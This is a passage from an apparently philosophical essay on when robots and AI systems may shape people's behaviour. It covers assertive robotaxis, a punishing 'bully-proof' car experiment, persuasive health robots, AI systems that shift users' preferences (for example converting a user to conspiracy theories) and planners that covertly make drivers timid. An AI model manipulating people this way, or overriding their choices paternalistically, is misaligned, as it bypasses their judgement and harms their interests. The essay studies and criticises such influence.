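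When two cars reached a four-way stop together, a Waymo used to let the other go. Now, if the Waymo arrives first, it is more likely to take its turn, Bindley explained in the WUKY interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). The exploitation argument supports this change, because the car is only taking a turn that belongs to it. Bindley's article also describes a Waymo that began accelerating as soon as a pedestrian in a crosswalk had cleared the front of the car. The argument gives much less support to this behaviour, because the pedestrian had not taken advantage of anyone.

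In the summer of 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymos were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (Domonoske, 2026, *Are robotaxis finally here?*). Domonoske adds that the comparison includes people who drive very badly. The figure doesn't separate assertive from cautious driving, and it cannot show whether assertive Waymos have made other drivers more considerate or more aggressive.

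### The one-lane bridge

A car could also remember how a person treated it and respond at their next meeting. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in an online game. A participant and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, 20 times in a row. In each round, whichever started noticeably closer to the bridge had the right of way. Participants started closer in half of the rounds. They could move forward, wait or reverse, and earned 13 cents a round minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

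The 18 people in the control group met a cautious car, which waited when they had the right of way and backed off the bridge if they drove on out of turn. Cooper and colleagues counted it as bullying if someone forced the car off the bridge when the car had the right of way and then finished first, or blocked it until the round ended after 26 seconds.

The 37 people in the experimental group met a car that followed the same rules until someone bullied it. The car honked while it was being bullied. In the next round, it took the bridge first and blocked it for 18 seconds, honking throughout, so that the person could earn no more than 2 cents. If the person respected the right of way in a round, the car cooperated again in the next.

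The researchers call this a Stackelberg punishment. Let π be the car's policy for the round and M(π) the person's best response to it. V_R and V_H are the expected payoffs of the car and the person, and θ is the cap on what the person may earn:

π* = the π that maximises V_R(π, M(π)), subject to V_H(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

The cap makes the policy a punishment, and the maximisation keeps the car from losing more than necessary when it punishes. The harshest punishment would be blocking the bridge indefinitely, but then the car would never get across either.

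Cooper and colleagues computed the policy on a simplified version of the bridge, where a person earned 12 cents if the car let them cross first and 10 cents if the car crossed first without delay. Bullying therefore gained a person about 2 cents, and the punishment then cost them 8 or 10. In the terms of the merging game, anyone with a δ above 0.25 would do better not to bully.

About 15% of participants in both groups never bullied the car. The remaining 16 people in the control group and 31 in the experimental group had all faced the same cautious car until they first bullied it.

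| | Control | Experimental |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0016). In the control group, people who discovered that the car would back off tended to make it do so at every opportunity, even though they knew this was unfair. Only 32% of the control group described their own driving as fair, compared with 73% of the experimental group. The punishments did little to turn people against the car, since 85% of the experimental group called its driving fair, compared with 91% of the control group.

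The experiment is good evidence that some people will exploit a car that always gives way, and that a car which responds can discourage them. It shows less clearly which part of the response mattered, because it combined honking with blocking. The researchers noticed that without the horn, people did not understand why the car behaved as it did. Participants' comments suggest that the slow rounds were the main deterrent. Still, more than half of those who bullied the car did so again after it had honked at them. Twenty rounds for a few cents each are also very different from a year of commuting.

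### Where the restraint comes from

The bridge car behaved well because its designers restrained it. Cooper and colleagues point out that the car would get the most reward by crossing first every time, wherever it starts. Without the cap, the formula leads to the same policy. In the experiment, the researchers hard-coded the car to respect other people's right of way, and it used the formula only in the round after someone had bullied it. The result therefore supports planning within rules, but not a car that simply maximises its own reward.

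The argument from unavoidable influence has a similar gap, because it uses "influence" in two senses. A robot cannot avoid having some effect on people, but it can avoid influence as Sagheb and colleagues formally define it, which covers only changes that raise the robot's reward. A car that always yields affects drivers a great deal without influencing them in that sense. Designers therefore have a reason to predict a robot's effects, but the argument doesn't settle what the robot should aim for.

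The exploitation argument also has a limit. It is a good reason for the car in the merging game to take turns instead of always waiting, but not for it to merge nine mornings out of ten. A planner that maximised the car's reward would choose the latter, but the car would then be exploiting the person.

Roboticists can reply that they decide what goes into the reward. A designer could subtract points whenever the car took someone else's turn, and the planner would then respect turns while still maximising reward. This is a fair reply, but the designer still has to decide which reward is ethical, and the argument from unavoidable influence does not settle that. A penalty is also weaker than a rule, because a large enough gain can outweigh it, as with the collision penalty in the highway simulation.

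Their better reply is that a designer who refuses to plan is also making a choice. A car that always yields gives priority to whoever is most aggressive, while its passengers and the patient drivers behind it have to wait. Once a company can foresee this effect, it bears some responsibility for it. I think this reply succeeds against the view that ignoring influence is the safe default, although some critics want robots that predict their effects on people but have no incentive to produce them.

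### Who may set the cap

Cooper and colleagues chose a cap of 2 cents as a compromise between always crossing first and blocking the bridge for good. A milder cap of 7 cents might have been enough. The car would have blocked the bridge for about 8 seconds instead of 18, and a bully would still have lost more than the 2 cents they had gained. On a real road, the company that runs the car would set the cap unless someone else did, and it has an interest in getting its passengers through quickly.

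Standing firm also differs from punishing. A car that has the right of way and refuses to reverse off the bridge only denies the other driver an unfair gain, whereas blocking the same driver the next day imposes a new loss for something already over. That kind of punishment is usually a job for the police and the courts. The car might also punish the wrong person, since the commuter may have been making way for an ambulance, or someone else may have been driving their car. To punish anyone, the company would have to keep records of who had behaved unfairly towards its vehicles. On a public bridge, everyone queuing behind the commuter would also have to wait the 18 seconds.

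One defence of the punishing car is that drivers already punish each other, by honking or refusing to let someone in, without anyone's authorisation. Unlike an angry driver, the car has a cap on how much it can punish, which a regulator could inspect and lower. Most participants also thought the car was fair, though they had only cents to lose.

Robotaxi companies have a practical reason to avoid punishing people. Changing Lanes observes that a provocation could get the companies banned. The essay also considers automatic fines based on the cars' camera footage, but expects no Western city to accept them. It prefers social pressure from a loud alarm or from a remote operator who tells the person to step away. This would keep the bridge car's horn but not its blocking, a combination Cooper and colleagues did not test.

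Public authorities already limit how these cars drive. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of incidents, and that the company then recalled its robotaxis for a software update. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes one incident, in which a Waymo tried to get past patrol cars that were holding back traffic and officers swerved into the gap to stop it. Those officers could see what the car was doing wrong, but an officer watching a car creep over a bridge could not tell that it was punishing someone for the day before. A regulator who wanted to enforce a cap would therefore need access to the car's software and its records of earlier meetings.

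## The view that influence must serve the person influenced

The case for planned influence leaves open what the robot should plan for. One answer is that a robot may shape someone's behaviour only if this advances that person's goals or good. On this view, a robot may get its owner to exercise, but a car may not train a commuter to yield just so its passengers arrive sooner. Both are influence under the roboticists' formal definition.

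In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as exploiting how people think and feel to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system or its designers, rather than the user's "reflective interests", roughly what the user would care about after thinking it over. They accept influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. Transparency and refusal matter most to people who think influence must be open, but even the requirement to serve the user's goals is hard to apply.

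One difficulty with this view is measuring whether influence serves the person. If designers reward a rehabilitation robot for keeping patients engaged, it may unintentionally learn to avoid the difficult exercises patients need, because patients prefer comfortable ones. The engagement figures would still look excellent. As Andriella and colleagues point out, researchers cannot find such a problem by checking whether the robot influences people. They have to compare the influence with the patient's reason for seeking treatment.

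### Robots that promote healthy habits

Robots that encourage exercise or a better diet are a favourable case for this view, because most people want to be healthy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, reviewed 39 studies of such robots. Exercise was the aim in 22 of them and diet in nine. The review sorts the robots' methods into 24 strategies, in four groups:

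- Coaching supports an action directly, through instructions, demonstrations or feedback.
- Counselling gets people to think about their own reasons. The robot might ask what worries them about their present habits.
- Social influence relies on authority, norms or favours. One robot told people that most others had already taken a drink.
- Persuasion-enhancing methods make the other strategies more effective. The robot might move closer, use the person's name or show sympathy.

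Coaching was the most common approach, with the robot giving feedback on performance in 23 studies. Counselling appeared in only three, although it suits this view best, because a robot that asks people what they want to change can find out their goals. A robot that cites what most people do can get someone to drink a glass of water without any information about that person.

There is little evidence about lasting change. In 25 of the 39 studies, people met the robot only once. The longest study ran for 119 sessions over three to six months, in a rehabilitation centre. Xu and colleagues did not try to establish which strategies work, because the studies differed too much to compare. They also warn that researchers cannot tell real persuasion from the effect of novelty after a single session with a robot.

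Most of the studies measured whether people did what the robot encouraged or felt motivated to do it. Researchers counted repetitions, coded videos and read sensors. Twenty studies asked about motivation, seven of them with a single rating question. A few came closer to asking for the person's own judgment, such as one that asked participants whether they would like to keep up the daily exercise with the robot.

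A robot can also improve one aspect of someone's life while making another worse. In one study, a robot urged people on with remarks such as "Can you even make it?" Xu and colleagues count this as evidence that negative encouragement can motivate people, but warn that repeated use may leave them feeling guilty, patronised or demoralised. They recommend measuring these harms as well as compliance. An increase in the number of squats someone does is not enough to show that the robot was good for them.

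### When the robot overrules its user

Paternalism is interference with someone's choices for their own good. Borenstein and Arkin distinguish weak from strong paternalism in *Robotic Nudges*. Weak paternalism prevents people from harming themselves when they would have chosen differently with more information or a clearer mind. Strong paternalism protects people even from choices they make freely, as a motorcycle helmet law does.

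Andriella and colleagues mention a user with diabetes who wants to eat a lot of ice lollies. A robot practises weak paternalism if it steers a confused user towards something else, and strong paternalism if it refuses to fetch the lollies for a user who understands the risk and still wants them. Andriella and colleagues want domain experts, users and ethicists to work out such cases together. They add that a user whose robot keeps overriding them will feel controlled, and that help becomes a problem when it replaces the user's judgement.

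Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book made nudges famous, regard nudging as a weak form of paternalism because it blocks no options. This is convincing for a single reminder, but less so for a companion robot that can repeat the reminder every day for years and learn when its owner is most likely to give in. Borenstein and Arkin observe that a parent may reward a child for behaving well, while a stranger usually may not, and infer that a robot's permissions should depend partly on how familiar it is with the user. But familiarity is not the same as authority, since even a lodger who has lived in a house for ten years has no right to manage the landlord's diet.

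Long-term influence also makes paternalism harder to see. Suppose that after six months of the robot's gentle discouragement, the user with diabetes no longer wants ice lollies. From then on the robot never has to refuse a request, and its records would show that it always did as the user asked, even though it had changed what the user asked for.

### Influence for someone else's benefit

Borenstein and Arkin are mainly interested in robots that nudge their owners to care more about other people. In one of their examples, a robot taps a working parent to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for a long time. Another robot reads its owner's calendar and suggests volunteering for an adult literacy campaign in a free hour. A third smiles when a child shares toys and looks disappointed when the child refuses.

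These nudges primarily benefit someone other than the person nudged, so Borenstein and Arkin place them outside ordinary paternalism and consider them ethically murkier. One could reply that becoming more generous is good for the owner too, which would make the nudges a case of moral paternalism, which protects people from damage to their own character. But almost any sacrifice could then count as a benefit to the person who makes it, and the requirement that influence serve the person influenced would rule out very little.

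A better question is what the owner already wants. Most parents want to notice when their child is lonely, so the tap may well serve the parent's own goals, even if it is annoying at the time. The volunteering reminder may well serve the owner's goals too, if the owner chose that setting. Borenstein and Arkin call a design where the owner chooses the nudge "opt in". In an "opt out" design, the nudge is on until the owner changes the setting, and in a "no way out" design, the owner cannot turn it off.

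Borenstein and Arkin's examples of "no way out" include the speed limiters on certain cars. A limiter may not benefit a driver who enjoys speeding and never crashes. It is justified mainly by the safety of everyone else. The view that influence must serve the person influenced cannot justify a limiter on that ground, so it needs at least an exception for preventing harm to others. Borenstein and Arkin leave open whether a robot's first duty is to its owner or to society.

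On the road, the problem goes beyond harm, because the person influenced is often not the robot's owner. In the merging game, a commuter who has always gone first would lose a point each morning by taking turns with the car. A strict version of the view would therefore forbid the car to influence the commuter to take turns, although taking turns is fair. If the commuter had always yielded, they would gain a point by taking turns, and the view would allow the same influence. It makes little sense for the car's permission to depend on who had been getting the better deal.

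A more plausible version of this view protects only what people are entitled to, not every advantage they happen to have. A car could refuse to yield when it has the right of way, even if this leaves the commuter worse off, but it could not train the commuter to give up their own turn for the sake of passengers in a hurry.

### Which version of the person counts?

So far, the person's goals have served as a fixed standard. But a robot that interacts with someone for years may change those goals. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have learned that soothing her worries about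 health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self might be horrified.

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible situations, and A is the set of actions open to the AI system. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. Each state θ includes everything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. (This θ is unrelated to the θ in the bridge experiment, which stood for the cap on a bully's earnings.) R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person, when in state θ, would give to an action a that turns situation s into s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads from situation s and cognitive state θ to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′.

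θ describes what the person wants from the robot, whereas the response rule φ in the framework of Sagheb and colleagues describes how the person reacts to it. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, but this model has one for each θ, and the system's actions can change the person's θ.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward under R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Engineers cannot avoid this ambiguity by treating θ as part of the situation and writing a single reward function, because they still have to decide which θ to use to score each step.

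### Diana and the personal trainer

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Whatever state she is in now, she will be energised at the next step if it nudges her and tired if it doesn't. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired.

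| | Trainer nudges | Trainer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Score from tired Diana | −100 | 10 |
| Score from energised Diana | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the trainer acts once a day for five days and Diana starts out tired. If it never nudges her, she stays tired and gives it 10 points a day, or 50 in total. If it nudges her every day, the first nudge scores −100, but she is energised on the other four days and gives it 100 points for each, for a total of 300.

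Whether the trainer nudges Diana depends on how far ahead it plans. Over two days, doing nothing earns 20 points and nudging earns 0. Over three days, doing nothing earns 30 and nudging earns 100, so a trainer that plans at least three days ahead will change what Diana wants. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions, where the person can change permanently from one to the other. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

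These totals follow one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, which uses Diana's scores at the time of each action. The table applies all eight to the five days, though the myopic figures cover only the first day.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Never nudge | Nudge every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Diana's on each day | 50 | 300 |
| Final | Diana's at the end | 50 | 500 |
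| Initial | Diana's at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Natural shifts | Those Diana would have given each day without the trainer | 50 | −500 |
| Constrained real-time | Diana's on each day, but the trainer may not alter how she changes | 50 | Not allowed |
| Myopic | Diana's today, ignoring all later days | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged | Those of whichever Diana the designer picks | 50 if tired, −500 if energised | −500 if tired, 500 if energised |
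| ParetoUD | Both Dianas', and neither may do worse than with no trainer | Allowed | Not allowed |

Carroll and colleagues devised the last of these, unambiguous desirability (UD), themselves. It requires every reachable version of the person to rate a policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another. In Diana's case, even one nudge in five days would lower the tired Diana's total from 50 to −60, so the trainer is never allowed to nudge her.

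The trainer therefore gets Diana moving under the real-time and final objectives, and under the privileged objective if the designer favours the energised Diana's preferences. Under the other objectives, it leaves her on the couch.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Under the real-time and final objectives, the system converts Bob for the same reason that the trainer nudges Diana.

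Most people would object to converting Bob. Many would approve of nudging Diana, although Carroll and colleagues consider her case hard to judge. A general objective that uses only the scores cannot reflect both opinions, because the two cases have identical scores. The scores omit what separates the cases, such as the falsity of Bob's new beliefs, so one could object that the model is incomplete. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this omission, but they doubt that designers could ever measure and include everything that matters.

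Relying on a person's original wishes can also lead to unwanted influence, even though it seems cautious. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but would dislike the life if he became one. Under the initial objective, an assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every further step at −10. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result. If the assistant first learned Bob's preferences after his conversion, the initial objective would have it keep him a conspiracy theorist and turn him back into one if he recovered, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in.

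A system that plans only one step ahead can still influence people in unwanted ways. A myopic news recommender will choose clickbait because users like it at first and the recommender doesn't account for their later disillusionment.

The constrained real-time and ParetoUD objectives avoid these results, but they forbid too much. A therapist or teacher often has to do things that a patient or student would rather avoid at the time. ParetoUD does allow some influence, as in another example where Taylor cannot choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But if even one version of a person strongly prefers to be left alone, ParetoUD rules out help that all the others would welcome.

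These are toy examples with invented scores. They show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would with real people. They also assume that the system knows all the person's reward functions and how they change, which makes the designer's task easier than it really is. The failures in these examples therefore don't come from poor information about what people want.

### Can anything settle the question?

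One reply is that people also have preferences about their preferences. Diana, on the couch, may wish she felt like exercising, whereas Bob presumably doesn't wish he believed in conspiracies. This would explain why the cases seem different. The DR-MDP cannot represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score actions and not the change from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting the reward functions score these changes may help.

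However, a robot could change these higher preferences too, and Bob may end up glad to have seen the truth. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George replies that most changes affect only ordinary preferences, and that people can still judge their welfare as long as the two levels don't change together. This is plausible for a trainer that someone uses for a few weeks, but a companion that shares someone's home for ten years has much more opportunity to change both.

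Philosophers have also proposed tests based on the person's own judgement. Carroll and colleagues report that L. A. Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Bob's conversion would pass this test, so Richard Pettigrew requires people to approve both before and after. He also has them judge by their "global" values, which give some weight to what they value at other times.

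The weighting could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Suppose that Diana, while tired, gives weight w to the scores she would have when energised and 1 − w to her present scores. Over the five days, nudging is then worth 1,000w − 500 to her and doing nothing is worth 50 − 550w, so she approves of the nudges if w is above about 0.35. Bob can reject his conversion by giving a weight near zero to the scores he would have as a conspiracy theorist.

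I find this the most promising reply, though it has two weaknesses. It assumes that the scores of different selves are on a common scale, which many philosophers and economists dispute. It also assumes that a person's weights are separate from their preferences, which Carroll and colleagues doubt. If they aren't separate, a robot that changes one will change the other.

A more ambitious standard is what the person would want if they were calm and fully informed. This fits the phrase "reflective interests", but nobody can observe such a person. Carroll and colleagues see no practical way to recover these ideal preferences from the feedback people give. A designer who used this standard would have to guess, and could easily mistake their own opinion for the person's better judgement.

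Prior agreement avoids the guesswork. Diana could tell the trainer on a good day to nudge her on bad ones. She has been both tired and energised many times, so she knows what she is agreeing to. Derek has never lived as a poet, so he doesn't know what he would be agreeing to. If the assistant holds Alice to her original request, it favours her earlier wishes over her current ones, even if she has changed her mind for good reasons. Prior agreement therefore works best when it covers moods that come and go and expires unless the person renews it.

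Borenstein and Arkin note that a robot's influence may be more reversible than that of a biomedical treatment meant to improve someone's character, because the owner can turn the robot off. This helps only if someone wants to turn it off. In the model, both Diana and Bob would return to their original state as soon as the system stopped, but neither would stop it once it had changed them. A designer could make the trainer pause for a day and then ask Diana whether to continue, but her answer would depend on the timing. After the pause she would be tired again and would refuse, although she would have agreed the day before.

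Turning a robot off doesn't always undo its effects. Andriella and colleagues warn that people who leave decisions to a robot may suddenly lose ability or confidence when it is taken away. They cite a care home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. Similarly, a commuter who has learned to drive aggressively around a self-driving car may keep the habit after the company withdraws the car.

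Objective accounts of well-being hold that some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. This easily explains the difference between Diana and Bob, since exercise is usually good for people and false beliefs are usually bad for them. It also gives a reason to object when a robot makes someone content with less.

Carroll and colleagues, however, would call this a privileged objective, and someone has to choose it. Borenstein and Arkin point out that ethical theories conflict and that a designer has to decide which to build in. Even people who agree that health matters may disagree about how much nagging a longer life is worth. An objective account is most useful for ruling out clear harms, such as making someone ill or telling them falsehoods. If a designer goes further and decides how much Diana ought to exercise, whatever she thinks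 on good days and bad, the result is strong paternalism.

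## The view that influence must be open to the person influenced

On this view, a robot may shape someone's future behaviour only through that person's own judgement, and a good result does not excuse bypassing it. Diana's trainer could wrong her by getting her off the couch in ways she had no chance to notice or think about, even if it did her nothing but good and she would say so if asked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away. He plausibly does the right thing on balance, but it is also plausible that he should have used an honest method if he had one. That second judgment is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone. Philosophers call this kind of wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but other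 considerations can outweigh it.

Many philosophers say manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. Others say that a manipulator treats a person as a thing. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators use reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Massimo Renzo objects even to well-meant manipulation, because someone who steers you towards your own goal still doesn't leave you free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

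This complaint applies when a robot uses its predictions about a person to get a result whether or not the person understands. Roboticists who plan influence seem open to it simply because they model a driver much like a physical object to be controlled, but predicting people is not disrespectful in itself. A doctor can predict how a patient will take bad news and use the prediction to explain it more clearly.

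### Does a car that makes a driver timid manipulate them?

Suppose an autonomous car merges in front of the same commuter every morning because its planner predicts that a few weeks of this will make the commuter timid. By the end of the month, the commuter slows down as soon as they see the car. The car has not lied or broken any traffic laws. Whether it has manipulated the commuter depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute.

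Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider an influence hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

The commuter can see each merge but not its long-term purpose, and watching more closely wouldn't reveal it. If a hidden purpose is enough for manipulation, the car manipulates the commuter. The requirement that manipulation exploit a weakness is harder to apply, because fear of a collision is sensible, but continuing to brake out of habit might count as a weakness.

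Suppose the company puts a notice on the car's rear window saying that the car merges to teach other drivers to yield. The car drives as before and the commuter becomes just as timid, yet on this account the manipulation has stopped. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, finds this kind of result unacceptable because it makes manipulation depend on how much the victim notices, when it should depend on what the manipulator does. The account also suggests that victims who could have noticed are partly to blame, and it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining companies. One could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough to make it manipulation, but this wouldn't cover the merging car, whose planner doesn't try to hide anything.

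In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed a different test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as a trickery account. He holds that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. On his account, manipulation is the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards.

On this account, the answer depends on whether the car is bluffing. If it would back off when challenged, but the daily merges have convinced the commuter that it never gives way, the car benefits from the commuter's false belief. If the car really would hold its course, the commuter's fear is accurate and passes Noggle's original test. The fear would become faulty only if it exceeded the danger, for instance if the commuter started braking for every car on the road. The commuter may also wrongly think that the car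 is merely in a hurry, but the plan would work just as well without that mistake.

Noggle's test needs some adjustment for machines. In his 1996 version, manipulators try to induce states that they themselves regard as faulty, but a car does not judge whether fear is appropriate. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the state is in fact faulty, and this version can be applied to a car.

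A car that really would hold its course pressures the commuter without misleading them. Some philosophers count pressure that falls short of coercion as a form of manipulation in its own right. Noggle's more recent account (2025) explains such pressure in terms of mistakes, claiming that it works when people act against their better judgement. This fits a commuter who thinks they should keep going but gives in for the sake of a quiet drive, but not one who yields to avoid a crash.

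Klenk defines manipulation by how the influencer chose the method. In his view, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons for doing so. He first called this disregard carelessness. He now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" suggested laziness, and many manipulators are clever and plan thoroughly.

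The merging car fits this description closely. Its planner may compare a hundred possible manoeuvres precisely, but it scores none of them higher for helping the commuter understand why they should yield. Merging does show the commuter one reason, since they would crash if they kept going. But the planner would have chosen the merge even if it hadn't shown this reason, as long as the commuter still yielded. Neither a notice in the rear window nor a policy of never bluffing would make the commuter's understanding count in the planner's choice.

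The table compares the three accounts on different versions of the car.

| Version of the car | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose secret, car would back off if challenged | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Purpose secret, car would hold its course | Manipulative | Only if the fear outgrows the danger | Manipulative |
| Purpose announced, car would hold its course | Not manipulative | Only if the fear outgrows the danger | Manipulative |
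| Car merges only where its lane ends, and signals early so that drivers can see why | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative, if the planner chose the signal for that purpose |

Klenk's account suits robots best in one respect, because engineers can inspect a planner's objective but not a commuter's awareness. But it counts a lot of behaviour as manipulative. The car that backed up at an intersection to let another driver go first would qualify, because it backed up only to change what the driver did. Klenk accepts such results because he doesn't use "manipulative" as a criticism. He thinks that parents often manipulate young children and are often right to. Designers can therefore use his account to pick out the planners that need a closer look, but they still need some other reason to call one of them wrong.

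### How a machine can meet the conditions without meaning to

Most of these accounts were developed with people in mind, and people have intentions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask what counts as manipulation by a system whose designers never intended it. They find four factors in earlier definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these factors into their own definition, because each is hard to measure and they doubt that all four are necessary.

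A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, the facts about the world that they affect, and the reward. The system has an incentive to control some fact if a path leads from its decision to its reward through that fact. For the merging car, such a path is

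merge today → commuter becomes timid → commuter yields next month → higher reward

This path exists only if the car's reward counts what happens next month. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about recommender systems, which cannot get a user addicted in one step but may be able to over many steps. Even with the incentive, a system may have had too little data or training to discover the behaviour.

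Intent is meant to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that do so by chance. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind and doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. They also report a more detailed definition by Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result.

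A planner like the one Sagheb and colleagues built can meet all four of Ashton's conditions. It compares merging with waiting, infers from the commuter's driving whether their response rule has changed, predicts how each merge will affect that rule, and receives a higher reward when the commuter yields. An engineer could verify each of these points in the software without attributing desires to the car.

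A car that learned to merge by trial and error is harder to judge, because any prediction it makes about the commuter may be hard to find in its neural network. Carroll and colleagues suggest using work by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Engineers could retrain the car with a simulated commuter who never becomes timid. If the retrained car merged much less often, that would be good evidence that the original merged to make the commuter timid. An untrained car that happened to swerve in front of someone would show no such change.

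Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether they are aware of this, but the question itself may prompt them to say yes. People can also be wrong about how a system works, as can its designers. Carroll and colleagues leave open which facts a person has to know for the influence to count as open. A commuter might know that a computer is driving, for example, but not that it remembers them from the day before.

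Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues cite Richens and colleagues' definition, in which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. In the merging game, the timid commuter scores less than they would with a car that always waited or one that took turns, so the car has harmed them by either comparison. But if the alternative is a human driver who would have pushed in just as often, the car has done no harm. The result depends on which alternative the researchers choose, and Carroll and colleagues point out that such choices can hide value judgements.

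The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to classify systems that influence people without human-like intent. One could drop intent as a requirement for manipulation, or conclude that machines never manipulate. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. One could also call a system manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This last option works well for robots because people choose their reward functions. Researchers chose the driving reward that always favoured a slower human driver, and they could have foreseen what a planner would do with it.

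### Why telling people may not be enough

*Knowledge Isn't Power*, by Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), argues that telling people about hidden influence and asking for their agreement often fails as a remedy with social robots, which use human-like or animal-like behaviour to communicate. The group of computer scientists and legal scholars starts from informed consent, the standard that doctors and researchers have to meet, which requires that people understand what they are agreeing to. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal", for example, may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

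Social robots are hard to understand because their outward behaviour doesn't match how they work. A robot that holds someone's gaze seems to be paying attention, when it is only tracking a face. Berzuk and colleagues call this mismatch a lack of congruence. A robot can also hide an ability, as when it turns its painted eyes away but keeps watching through a camera elsewhere on its head. The philosopher John Danaher considers hidden abilities the more serious problem, because people let their guard down when they think they aren't being watched.

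Even people who understand a robot may not be able to act on what they know. In one experiment that Berzuk and colleagues describe, a robot kept pressing people to continue a tedious task, although the researchers had told them they could stop at any time. Nearly half obeyed the robot despite protesting repeatedly, and many of them thought it was broken or mistaken. Some said they went along with it because they didn't think it could respond to anything new. Disclosure did not stop the robot from exerting social pressure as a person would, or make it less inflexible.

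This is good evidence that people who know they may leave don't always do so. It is weaker evidence about everyday life, since Berzuk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often script such studies to show an exaggerated effect. It also provides little evidence about cars, which don't smile or plead, although people readily see intentions in moving objects, even a stick.

Berzuk and colleagues advise designers to be as open as possible about the mismatch, to confine it to matters that have little bearing on whether someone would consent, and above all not to interfere with the decision to use the robot at all. They don't conclude that social robots are unacceptable.

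### Consent that has to last for months

Consent is harder when influence builds up over time. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue, without a new experiment, that people's behaviour can create their preferences as well as reveal them. Suppose a robot notices that its owner chose tea one afternoon and starts offering tea every day. The owner usually accepts, and after a few months they prefer tea. The robot would seem to have learned a taste that it had partly produced. An owner who agrees to a robot that "adapts to your preferences" may therefore not realise that it can also change those preferences.

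Nobody could list these effects on a consent form in advance, because they depend on how the owner and robot respond to each other. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, a guide for robot designers, accordingly treats the gradual shaping of preferences as a form of manipulation that matters especially in long-term interactions.

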